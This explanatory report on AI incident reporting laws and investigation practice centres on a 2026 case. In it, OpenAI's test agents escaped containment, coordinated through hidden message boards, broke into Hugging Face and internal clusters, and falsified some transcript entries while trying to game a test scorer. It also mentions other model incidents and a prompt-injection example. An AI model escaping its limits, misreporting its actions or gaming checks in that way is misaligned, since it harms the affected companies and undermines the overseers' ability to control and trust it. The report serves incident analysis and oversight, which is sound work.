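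The statement also cites no statute and does not define an incident. It refers to an agreement that leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September, which Trump has called "morally binding". For now, the pressure to report is mainly political. That may be enough to persuade a large company, since the task force's leaders include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and a Pentagon under secretary. But a developer unsure whether an event counts as an incident has no definition to consult.

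The task force is working on a more definite process. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it started a 120-day period, ending 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, is to build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

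The task force met again on 12 November. *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (Mercer, 2026) relays a Reuters account that members discussed national standards for how developers report safety incidents, but adopted none. They also discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. A 2015 law already protects companies from liability for some sharing of cyber-threat information, but it is due to expire on 11 December 2026.

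### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

The most precise federal definitions are in a voluntary document. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. (NSA is the National Security Agency, and CISA is the federal agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure security.)

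The document defines a control incident as one in which AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator set on the task or the measures that keep humans in charge. An incident counts whether it happens during development, testing or ordinary use, and even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

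In a cybersecurity incident, an information system is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source. The two often overlap, but each can happen without the other:

- An agent is supposed to practise on a copy of a government form and submits the real one instead. This looks like a control incident, as Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out, but nobody hacked anything.
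- A criminal hides an instruction in a web page, and an agent that reads the page sends the criminal its user's files. This is a cybersecurity incident. It isn't primarily a control incident, because the agent was following an instruction, even though the instruction came from an attacker.

The second distinction is useful to engineers because an agent that obeys the wrong person needs a different fix from one that goes beyond its task without being told to. It may be hard to apply on the first day, when a company often knows what the agent did but not why.

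The federal terms also differ from those of the incident databases. If an agent escapes its limits and hurts nobody, the federal agencies count this as a control incident, while the OECD would count it as a hazard at most. A blocked escape could count as a near miss under the federal terms, but the AI Incident Database usually leaves out events in which a system's own safeguard worked. Anyone who combines these sources will first need to translate between their terms.

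### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that the attack came from its own agents, which had been taking part in an internal test of their hacking abilities.

In California, only the fourth kind of critical safety incident could apply, because nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. Arnold and Llerena go through its conditions:

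1. *The model deceived its developer.* The agents got around restrictions that OpenAI had placed on them, which may qualify. But they may simply have used every available means to complete the task, and early public accounts did not show whether they tried to hide it.
2. *The test was not designed to provoke this behaviour.* This condition is arguably met, since OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skills in a closed environment and did not plan an attack on a real company.
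3. *The event showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.* This is the hardest condition to meet, because the harm was a long way from mass injury or a billion dollars in losses.

All three must hold at once. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief, reports that California officials said the incident did not reach the threshold. Arnold and Llerena's deeper objection is that the law gets the order wrong. A report is meant to start an investigation, but without one, a company often can't tell whether a model was deceptive or how much the risk has grown.

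OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but whether it had to is disputed. Hennis (2026) doubts it in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. Fischer and Presta also call the question unclear, and cite a Lawfare article for the argument that the Act's definition would not cover the attack. But in that article, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) say that the Hugging Face incident was reportable, though future ones may not be.

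The argument against a duty to report is that the attack may not have had any of the consequences the Act lists. It killed and injured nobody and did not disrupt critical infrastructure, so it would be reportable only if it counted as serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. The exemption for research might also apply, although Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house fall outside the Act.

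However, the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, calls on companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The Commission's guidance also counts such breaches as serious incidents. Neither document is binding law, and no court has ruled on the question. But a company that relies on the Code to show it obeys the Act would have struggled to justify not reporting, so OpenAI had good reason to report even if the Act alone did not require it.

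The attack is much easier to classify under the federal agencies' definition. It was a control incident because OpenAI's agents took significant actions that nobody had told them to take and broke through the limits on their test. It was also a cybersecurity incident, with Hugging Face as the target. But the practices are voluntary, and the agencies published them three months after the attack.

### How long the delays really are

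A company can be slow to discover an incident, warn the people affected, or tell the public. Most legal deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the incident, so they don't directly limit the delay in discovering it, which can be the longest of the three.

In July 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and notified the police in early October. Hoefer reports that the police complained of a roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. Nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a 72-hour reporting deadline would have shortened the delay by perhaps a week.

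The visa applications took even longer to discover. An Anthropic model filed one through the US State Department's public website in May and 19 more in August. Anthropic also discovered them in late September, told the department on 8 October and published a report the next day. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were not compromised. If Anthropic had found the May application within a few weeks, it might have prevented the other 19.

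OpenAI's breach of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, shows the opposite problem. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. A deadline that began at discovery would have made a difference in this case. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation.

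Google took nearly two months to disclose publicly that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Even if the European and Californian reporting duties had applied, they would have required Google to report to an authority, not to the public. Hugging Face's users heard about the attack on that company sooner because Hugging Face detected it itself and announced it five days before OpenAI did.

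Those duties also set no deadline for warning the victim. The federal practices do treat contacting affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public as separate steps. An affected company needs the warning first, because it may need to change passwords or shut down systems. The public can often wait a little longer, especially if early publication would reveal a weakness that others have not yet fixed.

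Very short deadlines can also slow the response to an incident, since the people writing the report may be the same people trying to stop the damage. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes that developers notify the government within 24 hours of discovering an incident that threatens national security. Arnold and Llerena think that a few severe cases need to be reported this quickly, but that many others, including events like the Hugging Face breach, could allow more time. Where a full report would interfere with the response, they suggest sending a simple notice first and the details later. The EU similarly allows an incomplete first report, and OpenAI in effect accepted the principle when it apologised to Australia.

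A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident also gives the company a reason not to look hard for incidents. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem with risk assessments. If only an assessment can trigger a report, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, a company can avoid reporting by doing fewer or weaker assessments. A reporting deadline therefore works best alongside a duty to monitor.

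### Should companies have to report near misses?

GovAI's brief recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. According to the brief, the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, the companies that were attacked and the AI companies' own disclosures, even though California and the EU already had reporting laws. GovAI concludes that those laws have important gaps.

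Internal use matters because developers usually use their strongest models before anyone else, sometimes with fewer safeguards. One of the models behind the Hugging Face attack had not been released. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and public models to grow. If it does, reporting laws that focus on products already on sale would leave governments even less informed about the strongest models.

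A collection of near misses can expose weaknesses before anyone gets hurt. Hoefer argues that it could also show which safeguards catch problems and which alarming behaviours seldom lead to harm. Knowing which behaviours seldom lead to harm would help companies too, because they could worry less about them.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, favours narrower requirements focused on critical incidents that involve very specific capabilities. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), he warned that sweeping requirements would be cumbersome and might "not produce information that's all that useful". He also said that reporting could expose companies to lawsuits, which would make a reporting policy hard to pass.

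Thierer said this in December 2025, before the summer's break-ins. The break-ins strengthen the case for wider reporting, but they don't refute his argument. The American state laws are narrow because they require extreme harm or proven deception, while Thierer's proposal is narrow because it covers only certain capabilities. A rule that required developers to report whenever their agent entered an outside system without permission would also be narrow. It would have covered Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and the Gemini intrusions, and a company could apply it without having to decide whether the agent was deceptive. It would probably have missed the false murder tip, because the tip came through a channel open to everyone.

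Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national incident database, argues instead that reporting can help companies in court. They have to show that they acted reasonably, and a record of reporting incidents and learning from them is evidence that they did. This is convincing for a company that fixed the problem, but if it was still ignoring the weakness three months after reporting it, the report would be strong evidence against it. Hoefer points out that a candid report records what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is what a plaintiff wants to establish. The fear of litigation is therefore reasonable, and it will probably make reports less candid unless the law limits how others can use them.

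Several proposals combine different kinds of reporting instead of choosing between a wide and a narrow duty. Jeanmarie would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, but would leave near misses to voluntary reporting. In *AI Incidents: Key Components for a Mandatory Reporting Regime*, written for CSET, Dixon and Frase (2025) propose a single system for mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, distinguishes formal incident reports from informal briefings, in which a developer might tell an agency about a new capability or an early test result.

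Companies would more readily accept voluntary reporting of near misses, but a regulator that received 40 reports from one developer and none from another could not tell which had better safeguards. Compulsory reporting would make the comparison somewhat fairer, as long as the law defined a near miss precisely enough that companies counted the same kinds of events.

The AI Office also has to read the reports it receives. Suppose that ten developers each sent it 100 near misses a week, and that each took half an hour to assess. That would take 500 hours a week, or about 13 people working full time. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, and they could easily overlook serious cases among so many reports. Apollo Research describes the same trade-off in cybersecurity, where a definition that is too narrow misses attacks and one that is too wide creates needless work.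 It adds that a complicated definition takes time to apply, because staff have to work out whether an event qualifies while the damage continues.

Arnold and Llerena would reduce the reporting load by letting companies send most information in periodic, aggregated reports and save individual reports for severe events. Regulators could also adjust the list of reportable events, dropping a type once they understood it well. An event would belong on the list if information about it is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risk. By that standard, the first time an agent files a visa application by itself is worth a report, but the two-hundredth harmless attempt blocked by the same filter could be counted in a quarterly table.

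The reports also need to reach someone who can use them. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict what agencies may share from companies' assessments of their internal AI use, although the federal government is better placed to handle national security threats. A warning about a dangerous model could therefore arrive on time at a state office that lacks the expertise to judge it and isn't allowed to pass it on to the federal government.

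## How is a serious incident investigated?

An incident report often reaches a regulator before anyone knows what caused the incident. Investigators reconstruct the events from records, work out which conditions made them possible, and judge whether the same thing could happen again. The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is probably the best public example for AI, because OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside researchers all published accounts of the attack.

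### The attack and the warnings before it

The attack grew out of a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which an AI agent has to break into software and retrieve a code, called a flag, to prove its success. Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to test the models' full capabilities. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

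Neither barrier held. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Some days later, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's customer data was unaffected.

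Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July a security alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI led its staff to the agents, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence. OpenAI had taken a week to learn what its agents had done. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) blames the delay on inadequate monitoring.

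There had been earlier warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stressed. OpenAI sets them out in its technical report:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for each other, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
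- On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked a shared internal service offline. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it.
- On 7 July, after repairs, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. By the next day the agents had a new message board and internet access.

The responders in June knew about the message board, but OpenAI writes that its existence was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July outage. Knowing about it would have changed how they read the evidence. This gap in knowledge between teams is an organisational cause, and it may matter as much as anything the models did. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner, and was still reviewing how it handled them when it published.

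### What the outside team could see

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two researchers to OpenAI's offices, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agreement of 29 July limited the team to seven questions, mainly about what the agents did, why they did it, and whether they collaborated or hid their actions. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. The team was not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, so the missed warnings were mostly outside its remit.

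Within those limits, over six days, METR's team spoke in depth with nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning. It also received more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text. It allowed METR to publish 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company contained more than 100. METR states that, apart from the omissions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions. One of the noted omissions concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model, which anyone looking for the origin of the behaviour would want to know.

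The sample improved during the investigation. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that probably exaggerates how many agents took part. After METR pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, of agents that had used the main message board, whether or not they went on to attack anything. To check the new set, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

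### What it found, and where it differed from OpenAI

About 1,200 agents made contact on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many ExploitGym tasks are faulty and can't be solved as intended, so agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. Within four hours they had a method that worked for every task, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. They apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

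OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check. Any agent that submitted a flag it got by cheating would have passed, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

In late July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarised OpenAI's initial account as agents breaking in to steal solutions. OpenAI's technical report still emphasises the search for solutions, although its shorter summary also discusses the agents' worries about the scorer. METR judged that the scorer mattered more, partly because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. OpenAI could hide the answers better if the agents were looking for them, but removing the faulty tasks would make more sense if the agents were trying to get around a scorer because their tasks were impossible.

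The two investigations also seem to disagree about whether agents managed to falsify the record. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which agents had made the record misstate what happened. Both statements may be true if OpenAI meant that no agent altered a log after it was written, since METR found no successful case of that either. The false entries METR found were all small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Greenblatt adds that the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

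METR also could not establish why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Its remit did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

METR was also unsure of parts of its own analysis. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (pieces of words), so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the model was lying in its analysis, but the team doubted that they would have noticed if it was.

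### Sorting the causes

Root cause analysis continues past the first plausible explanation. "The agents cheated" is true, but it doesn't identify what needs to change. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose sorting the causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors are choices made in designing and developing the agent. Contextual factors lie in the situation, including the tools available to the agent. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent understands information or makes decisions. Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of an incident, but they arise from system and contextual factors.

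In one example, a web page contains malicious text that takes over an agent's goals. The page is a contextual factor, and the failure to filter what the agent reads is a system factor. A developer could therefore improve the filter, block such pages, or both.

The Hugging Face attack has causes in all three groups, and each group calls for different evidence:

| | In this attack | Evidence an investigator needs |
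|---|---|---|
| System factors | training that rewarded some cheating and improvised contact between agents; safeguards turned off | training records, model versions, safeguard settings |
| Contextual factors | impossible tasks; a shared service that agents could misuse; requests from other agents | task instructions, records of tool use, logs of shared services |
| Cognitive errors | a false belief about the scorer; trust in other agents' instructions | transcripts that include the agent's reasoning |

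There is strong evidence linking the impossible tasks to the agents' use of the message board. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer also used the board more. These two causes are hard to separate, because an agent with an impossible task is also likely to spend longer on it.

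To look for system factors, OpenAI searched the records of earlier training. It found that agents had increasingly probed systems they were supposed to leave alone, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. These findings make it plausible that training contributed to the attack, which is all OpenAI claims. A firmer conclusion would require training a similar model without those rewards and comparing the two.

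In a simpler experiment, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked systems outside its ExploitGym task, first in the research setup and then with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. The rate was more than 100 times lower in the customer setup. This suggests that the setup strongly affects the model's behavior, but the experiment changed the instructions and the software together, so it cannot show which of them made the difference.

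The category of cognitive errors fits this incident least well. The agents' belief about the scorer was a mistake, but they mostly did not join the attack because of a misunderstanding. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway because they thought it would help the group. One agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An investigator could call this flawed decision-making, but would still have to explain why the agents gave so much weight to helping each other, which is a question about their training.

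The framework also focuses on the agent, but people made the decision on 27 June to let the test continue and the decision to restart on 7 July. A full analysis of the incident needs to cover both decisions.

### Why causes are hard to establish

Rerunning an AI agent may not reproduce what it did during an incident, because an agent may behave differently each time it runs, even with the same instructions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong pointed to one agent that judged an attack malicious and refused to take part, while hundreds of others joined in.

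Rare behaviour takes many runs to reproduce. If an agent misbehaves in one run out of 200, an investigator who repeats the task 100 times has a 61% chance of seeing nothing wrong. It takes about 600 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. METR could not run the main model at all, because OpenAI had encrypted it after the incident and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers had no access either. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it ruled out the most direct test of why the model acted as it did.

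Missing records are a more ordinary problem. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends that organisations keep at least the prompts, outputs, tool calls and queries to any connected database. Amazon Web Services (2026) warns that its customers often lack this evidence, and that if they did not collect it before an incident, it will not exist afterwards. Even OpenAI's transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct the times, and most transcripts lacked a small part of what the agent had done.

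With many agents, it is also difficult to say which one caused what, and an investigator who reads only one transcript may just see an agent doing what another agent asked. One agent coordinated much of the effort to cheat the scorer, and METR found that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it. But its share of all assignments was only about 10%, and by 11 July, when the attack was at its height, that share had dropped to about 5% as other coordinators took over. Stopping that agent might have delayed the attack, but probably wouldn't have prevented it.

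Attribution can also be uncertain when an incident involves more than one company. OpenAI and Hugging Face each investigated a break-in for about a day before realising it might be the same one, and they needed evidence from both companies to connect the two. Most outsiders have much less evidence, and Pittaras and McGregor (2022) note in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* that outsiders seldom know the exact causes of AI incidents. Their Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy is useful for finding similar cases, but it could not have uncovered the agents' mistake about the scorer.

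### Keep the evidence, stop the agents, check before restarting

Three of the practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 cover what a company should do right after it discovers an incident: collect, keep and analyse evidence, shut down the unwanted activity, and verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. What happened at OpenAI in July shows why each of these is harder than it sounds.

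*The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an early-stage proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts preserving evidence first, so that a preferred explanation doesn't become the official account. The evidence also has to be kept where the agents can't alter it. OpenAI saved the compromised service's storage on 5 July, before rebuilding the service. But it didn't copy the second message board until 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control to edit or delete messages. METR thinks the agents probably didn't do so, but can't rule it out.

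To shut down the activity, a company has to know everything that is running. OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym tests on 19 July and blocked the test completely the next day. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of research models, but on 29 July they found one more version and shut that down too. The federal agencies advise companies to build ways to stop agents quickly and to decide in advance how to respond to different events. With such rules in place, the on-call staff on 27 June might not have had to judge whether a message board between supposedly isolated agents was serious enough to stop a test.

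OpenAI's first response failed after the tests resumed on 7 July. Its engineers had already closed the routes they knew about, but the agents found another within a day. Closing known routes does not show that there are no others. To check containment, a company also has to try to break it, preferably with tools as capable as the agents it is about to restart, and in a place where a breach would do no harm.

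An incomplete clean-up after one incident can lead to another. On 19 July, a different internal model came across material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Investigators who looked for the cause only in that model's training would have missed the part played by the incomplete clean-up.

### What the AI Office wanted to know

The EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic, among other things, how many incidents there had been and what changes they had made. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not allow it to examine whether the attack was part of a pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The AI Office's inquiry could therefore fill this gap, although the public has not seen the companies' replies.

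An early account of an incident may contain little detail, as OpenAI's public disclosures show. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, added seven bullet points about a week later (Fortune, 2026), and published its full technical report on 26 August. A regulator that stopped asking for information in July would have known much less about what happened.

If the Office opens a formal investigation, it could try to test the model behind the attack itself. OpenAI moved the research model into restricted storage instead of deleting it, so testing it is still technically possible. Whether the Office may demand this depends on how far the AI Act covers internal research, which is unsettled.

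### Comparing three kinds of investigation

| | Company investigates itself | Company invites an outsider | Regulator inquires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | OpenAI's technical report | METR and Redwood Research | the AI Office's questions |
| Access | everything the company kept | what the company agrees to share | what the law lets it demand, possibly including the model |
| Independence | none | separate staff and judgement, but the company sets the scope | separate from the company, but dependent on its answers unless it can check them |
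| Power to publish | the company decides | the outsider publishes, after the company's redactions | limited by the protection of business secrets |

Only the company can start investigating within hours, and it needs no one's permission to look at its own logs. It also has the most to lose from what it finds. Self-investigation can still be candid, as when OpenAI published embarrassing details, including the advice on 27 June to let the test continue, but readers cannot tell what a company has left out.

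As an invited outsider, METR changed the account of the agents' motive, found false entries in the transcripts, and got OpenAI to supply a better sample. But its work depended on OpenAI's goodwill throughout. METR says it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on LessWrong criticised OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates crashes. That would probably require a permanent body with legal powers.

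The victim is a useful fourth source. Hugging Face published its own 23-page report, to which OpenAI contributed. Hugging Face could describe what had reached its servers, but not what the agents had been reasoning about. Investigators can also check the victim's account against evidence from the other side. For example, Hugging Face reported that it cut off the attackers on 13 July, and METR found the same date in the agents' transcripts.

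Some weaknesses of invited investigations come from their timing. METR and OpenAI settled their terms eight days after OpenAI disclosed its role, when the company already knew roughly which questions would be awkward. METR wants companies to log such incidents routinely and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's work. NIST, NSA and CISA list partnerships with external auditors and evaluators among the preparations to make before an incident. A company that agrees on access, scope and redactions in advance has to choose them without knowing whom they will protect.

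## How should a monitoring body be designed?

A permanent body with its own legal powers would not need an invitation, as METR did, but whoever sets one up has to settle what it is for, whose reports it takes and what it may do with them. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim compared the reporting systems of nine American safety-critical industries, including aviation, nuclear power and dams. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, they reduce the design to seven choices:

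| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | learning how to prevent harm; holding someone accountable for it |
| Who submits and receives reports | companies, employees, users, victims and others; regulators, other agencies or private groups |
| Type of incident | safety, security or rights |
| How far the risk has materialised | a flaw, a flaw exposed to the outside world, a near miss, or harm |
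| Enforcement | voluntary or mandatory |
| Anonymity | open, confidential or anonymous |
| What follows a report | sharing, public disclosure, an audit or regulatory action |

### Learning or accountability

People who know how an accident happened often have good reasons to keep quiet, so a body that aims to learn from them has to make it safe to talk. But holding people accountable requires the power to penalise them, which makes talking risky. Wei and Heim find that systems that aim for both learning and accountability are rare in practice, and suggest building a separate system for each.

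In the invented pharmacy case, the buyer who ordered the double-strength syrup without telling the chatbot team could explain better than anyone how the overdoses happened. The buyer might well tell this to a researcher, but probably not to an official deciding whether to fine the chain.

The United States divides aviation safety work among three agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the rules and punishes people who break them. The space agency NASA collects confidential reports, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes. People who want "an aviation model" for AI may mean either NASA's system or the NTSB's, which work quite differently.

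### How the two aviation models work

Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude, with no other aircraft nearby. The pilot can describe the mistake on a form and send it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the FAA. NASA's analysts read the report and phone the pilot if anything is unclear. They then date-stamp the part of the form with the pilot's name, return it to the pilot, and keep no copy. The rest goes into a public database, and the analysts alert the FAA and the industry to hazards that need attention.

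The stamped slip protects the pilot. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, such as from radar, it can still open a case, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the pilot reported within ten days, the mistake was unintentional, and the pilot had no violation on record for the previous five years. The FAA also cannot use the report itself against the pilot. Neither protection covers crimes or accidents. ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1975.

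The NTSB investigates the accidents that ASRS leaves out. It can demand evidence, and it invites the airline, the manufacturer and others with technical knowledge to help establish the facts. The board alone decides on the probable cause and publishes its report and recommendations. It cannot fine anyone or ground an aircraft, and the FAA may reject its advice, although the transport department has to answer within 90 days. US law also bars the board's conclusions from lawsuits for damages, but plaintiffs can use the facts its investigators gathered. Wei and Heim think that the board's lack of regulatory power makes investigations more collaborative, and that companies also take part to get access to the information.

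Separating the people who collect reports from those who punish violations would work for AI too. Bills in Congress have proposed voluntary reporting systems within NIST, which has no regulatory power over AI companies, just as NASA has none over airlines.

Removing names would hide the source of a report less well in AI than in aviation, at least when the reporter is a company. Any of thousands of pilots could have reported a wrong altitude, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a report that hundreds of agents had escaped from a hacking test could have come from very few of them.

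AI companies might also not support a system like ASRS. The Federal Railroad Administration copied ASRS and had NASA run the copy, but only 23 of 800 American railroad companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. AI developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary schemes with unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. The same AI model can also fail in a pharmacy, a bank and a court, so its failures aren't confined to one industry as pilots' mistakes are.

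The investigation board is a better fit for AI, at least for discrete events such as the Hugging Face attack. An AI board could likewise demand evidence and use technical experts from the companies involved. The main difference is that the only evidence of an AI incident may be logs on a company's servers, rather than the physical wreckage of a crash. GovAI therefore wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve, and to require more reliable ways of attributing an action to a particular agent. A board that waits for a discrete event would never investigate harms that build up over months, such as a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot.

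### Who reports, and to whom

Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten other sources contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add detail to another 7% that someone else also filed. Evidence about AI is at least as scattered, so a monitoring body that collects reports only from developers will miss much of it.

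A public website would not fix this. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers reported product problems to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a government agency. A parent in the pharmacy case would most likely complain to the chain, and the monitoring body would hear about it only if the chain was required to pass complaints on or chose to.

A regulator that receives a report can act on it, but companies and their staff may be afraid to send one. Regulators can also have a motive not to look for incidents, because a long list may suggest that the regulator has been doing a bad job. An agency without regulatory powers wins trust more easily, but it cannot order changes.

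Companies can also report to each other. Leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to their models and capabilities that could do large-scale harm. Engineers are probably more candid with other engineers than with officials. But outsiders can hardly tell whether such an arrangement works, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) reports that details of the agreement's implementation and use are unclear.

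### Safety, security and rights

Safety work keeps an AI system from harming people, while security work protects the system from attackers. A pharmacy chain that publishes how its chatbot gave the wrong dose helps other pharmacies, but a developer that publishes how a thief copied its model may help the next thief. Security staff can often patch a vulnerability, whereas a model's wrong answers are probabilistic and harder to remove.

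Reporting systems tend to leave out rights incidents, such as a hiring tool that discriminates. Most of the systems that Wei and Heim reviewed do not accept both safety and rights reports, perhaps because people, rather than machines, used to be the ones violating rights. The EU's AI Act covers both in one definition.

A single body for all three types needs experts in discrimination law as well as computer security. Separate bodies can specialise, but each may assume that a mixed case belongs to another. A single intake desk with specialist teams behind it would avoid most of these problems. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is already an intake desk for other hazards. It takes reports of pollution, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and forwards each to the right agency.

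### How close to harm an event must come

In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A monitoring body that accepted only reports of harmful events would have missed about four fifths of these incidents. But by another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event, so a body that accepts reports of near misses needs far more staff to read them.

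Wei and Heim describe a consensus that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss. They also suggest that flaws that have not yet caused an event may need a separate reporting channel. Users rarely discover such flaws, and the researchers who do can supply technical detail that doesn't belong on a complaint form.

### Compulsory or voluntary

A legal duty to report gets companies to submit reports. By one analysis, manufacturers under such a duty submit about 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's central database for medical products. But a duty applies only to what its wording covers. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Carmakers exploited the road safety regulator's vague demands by denying that defects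 existed, and one later recalled cars for the defects the regulator had identified.

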